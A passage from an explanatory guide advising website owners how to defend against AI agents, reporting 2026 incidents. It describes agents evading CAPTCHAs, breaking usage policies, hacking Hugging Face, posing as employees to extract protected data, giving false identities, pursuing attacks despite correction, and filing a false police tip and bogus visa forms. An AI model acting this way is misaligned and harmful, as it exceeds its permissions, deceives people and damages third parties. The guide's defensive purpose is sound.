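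A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs, is a weaker barrier than it used to be. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* lists evading a CAPTCHA among the events of the Hugging Face attack. A CAPTCHA also keeps out agents that real customers send.

Agents that a site blocks may still answer questions about it without reading it. In one run published by Ora, an agent couldn't load Gemini's website but explained the service anyway, mostly from pages it found through web searches. One run can't show how common this is, but if a hotel blocks agents, some customers will probably get its parking prices from an old review or book another hotel.

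The hotel could offer agents a plain page with its prices, parking and check-in times that they can read without filling in a form. It could then be stricter about everything else. The page might also prevent some attacks, since many of the agents that attacked websites in 2026 had first failed to get ordinary information. It would not have helped Epoch, because the answers the agents wanted didn't exist.

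### Rules and messages for agents

Owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of a site, but the file can't enforce this. Google's fetchers that act on a user's request, for example, generally ignore it. An owner should never list a private folder there, because anyone can read the file and learn where the folder is.

Terms of use don't reliably stop agents either. Cable and colleagues found that agents sometimes broke the explicit usage policies of US government websites. Written terms may still help in a later dispute, especially if the owner also writes directly to the operator, as Facebook did to Power Ventures.

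During an attack, a clear error message may help more than a bare error, which an agent may not recognise as a refusal. A hotel's site, for example, could reply that the price isn't available online and give a phone number. When a visitor exceeds a limit, the server can send the standard code for too many requests and the number of seconds to wait. A well-behaved agent can follow this instruction, which gives no advantage to a badly behaved one.

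Hugging Face included a note to AI agents in its security.txt, a file where websites publish their security contacts. In the note, which Willison quotes, the company refers agents to a public hacking benchmark on GitHub and tells them there is "no need to hack us". The note is partly a joke, and no published evidence shows that an agent has obeyed it.

Such notes may not work. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Agents trained to ignore planted instructions may also ignore an owner's plea, since both are text from an outside website. A plain statement of fact, such as "this is a real hotel", may therefore work better than an order.

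### Decoys and hotlines

A decoy works as an alarm because ordinary visitors have no reason to request it. The hotel could create a fake backup folder that no page links to and have the server alert someone whenever a visitor tries to open it. The folder should contain only invented data, and it should sit on a separate machine because a decoy can attract a lot of traffic. A decoy that looks promising may also keep a persistent agent on the site longer. Epoch's decoy didn't keep the agents away from the real targets, since they also tried to reach the FrontierMath logs.

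Symantec learned much more from its decoy, which imitated an exposed AI system. An agent that Symantec called Skynet tried to take over the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions. These described more than 70 attack tools and let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A fake hotel folder would not collect such instructions, because a visiting agent has no reason to send them there.

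Interia GeekWeek reports that Epoch's hotline helped researchers understand the agents' goals. But it received 487 messages in three hours, which would take one person more than eight hours to read at a minute each. The agents also gave false identities, so staff should never grant access because of such a message. If a message seems to come from a colleague, they should call that colleague on a number they already have.

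An owner also should not connect the hotline to an AI assistant that can open private records. In Trajectory Labs' tests, agents posed as employees to get an assistant to reveal protected data. For most owners, a contact point for human operators is more useful. It should be easy to find, and someone should check it every day, including weekends.

But owners can't count on the operator to tell them about an attack. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties, according to a statement quoted in TheZvi's *What Also Happened*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* relays a report that the two companies and outside researchers have far more cases to examine. These figures suggest that notices will be slow, but they don't show how many victims are still uninformed, because many of the cases may not have affected an outsider.

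### Repairs that remove easy targets

Many of the weaknesses that agents found in 2026 were ordinary. Hugging Face concluded from its own case that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted by Willison), because agents can try more routes and replace failed ones faster. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that whether the attacker is a person or an AI matters surprisingly little, since the same signals reveal both. Sophos sells products that look for those signals, but the 2026 cases mostly support its advice to leave fewer openings.

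A site that accepts changes by GET is easy to fix. The software should accept an edit, booking or deletion only by POST, and only with an unguessable value from the site's own form. Agents also used old sites other than the German wiki for messages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that they used at least ten sites, including the personal pages of two Polish tech workers. An owner who no longer looks after a wiki can replace it with a read-only copy, which keeps the old pages available and prevents agents from writing to them.

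Test servers and internal tools should require a login or accept connections only from the owner's network. Outsiders can find many servers that the site doesn't link to, because public logs of security certificates list their names. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code, and OpenAI's agents used it during the Hugging Face attack.

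An owner who finds a leaked password or key should cancel it as well as remove it from the page, because someone may already have copied it. A site that issues keys should also look for keys its customers have leaked, like those that agents used against Hugging Face. GitHub can alert some services when it finds their keys in public code. Limiting what each key can do reduces the damage from leaked keys that the owner doesn't find. Staff accounts need long passwords and a second login step.

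Site owners should also check form submissions on the server. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, but the Associated Press reports that the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. More convincing submissions might have got through, so staff should still confirm any submission that could have serious consequences.

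The hotel in Porto probably rents its website from a supplier and can't make most of these repairs itself. It can ask the supplier whether opening any link changes data, whether a test copy of the site is open to the public, and how long logs are kept. Its own staff can remove old accounts and turn on two-step login in an afternoon.
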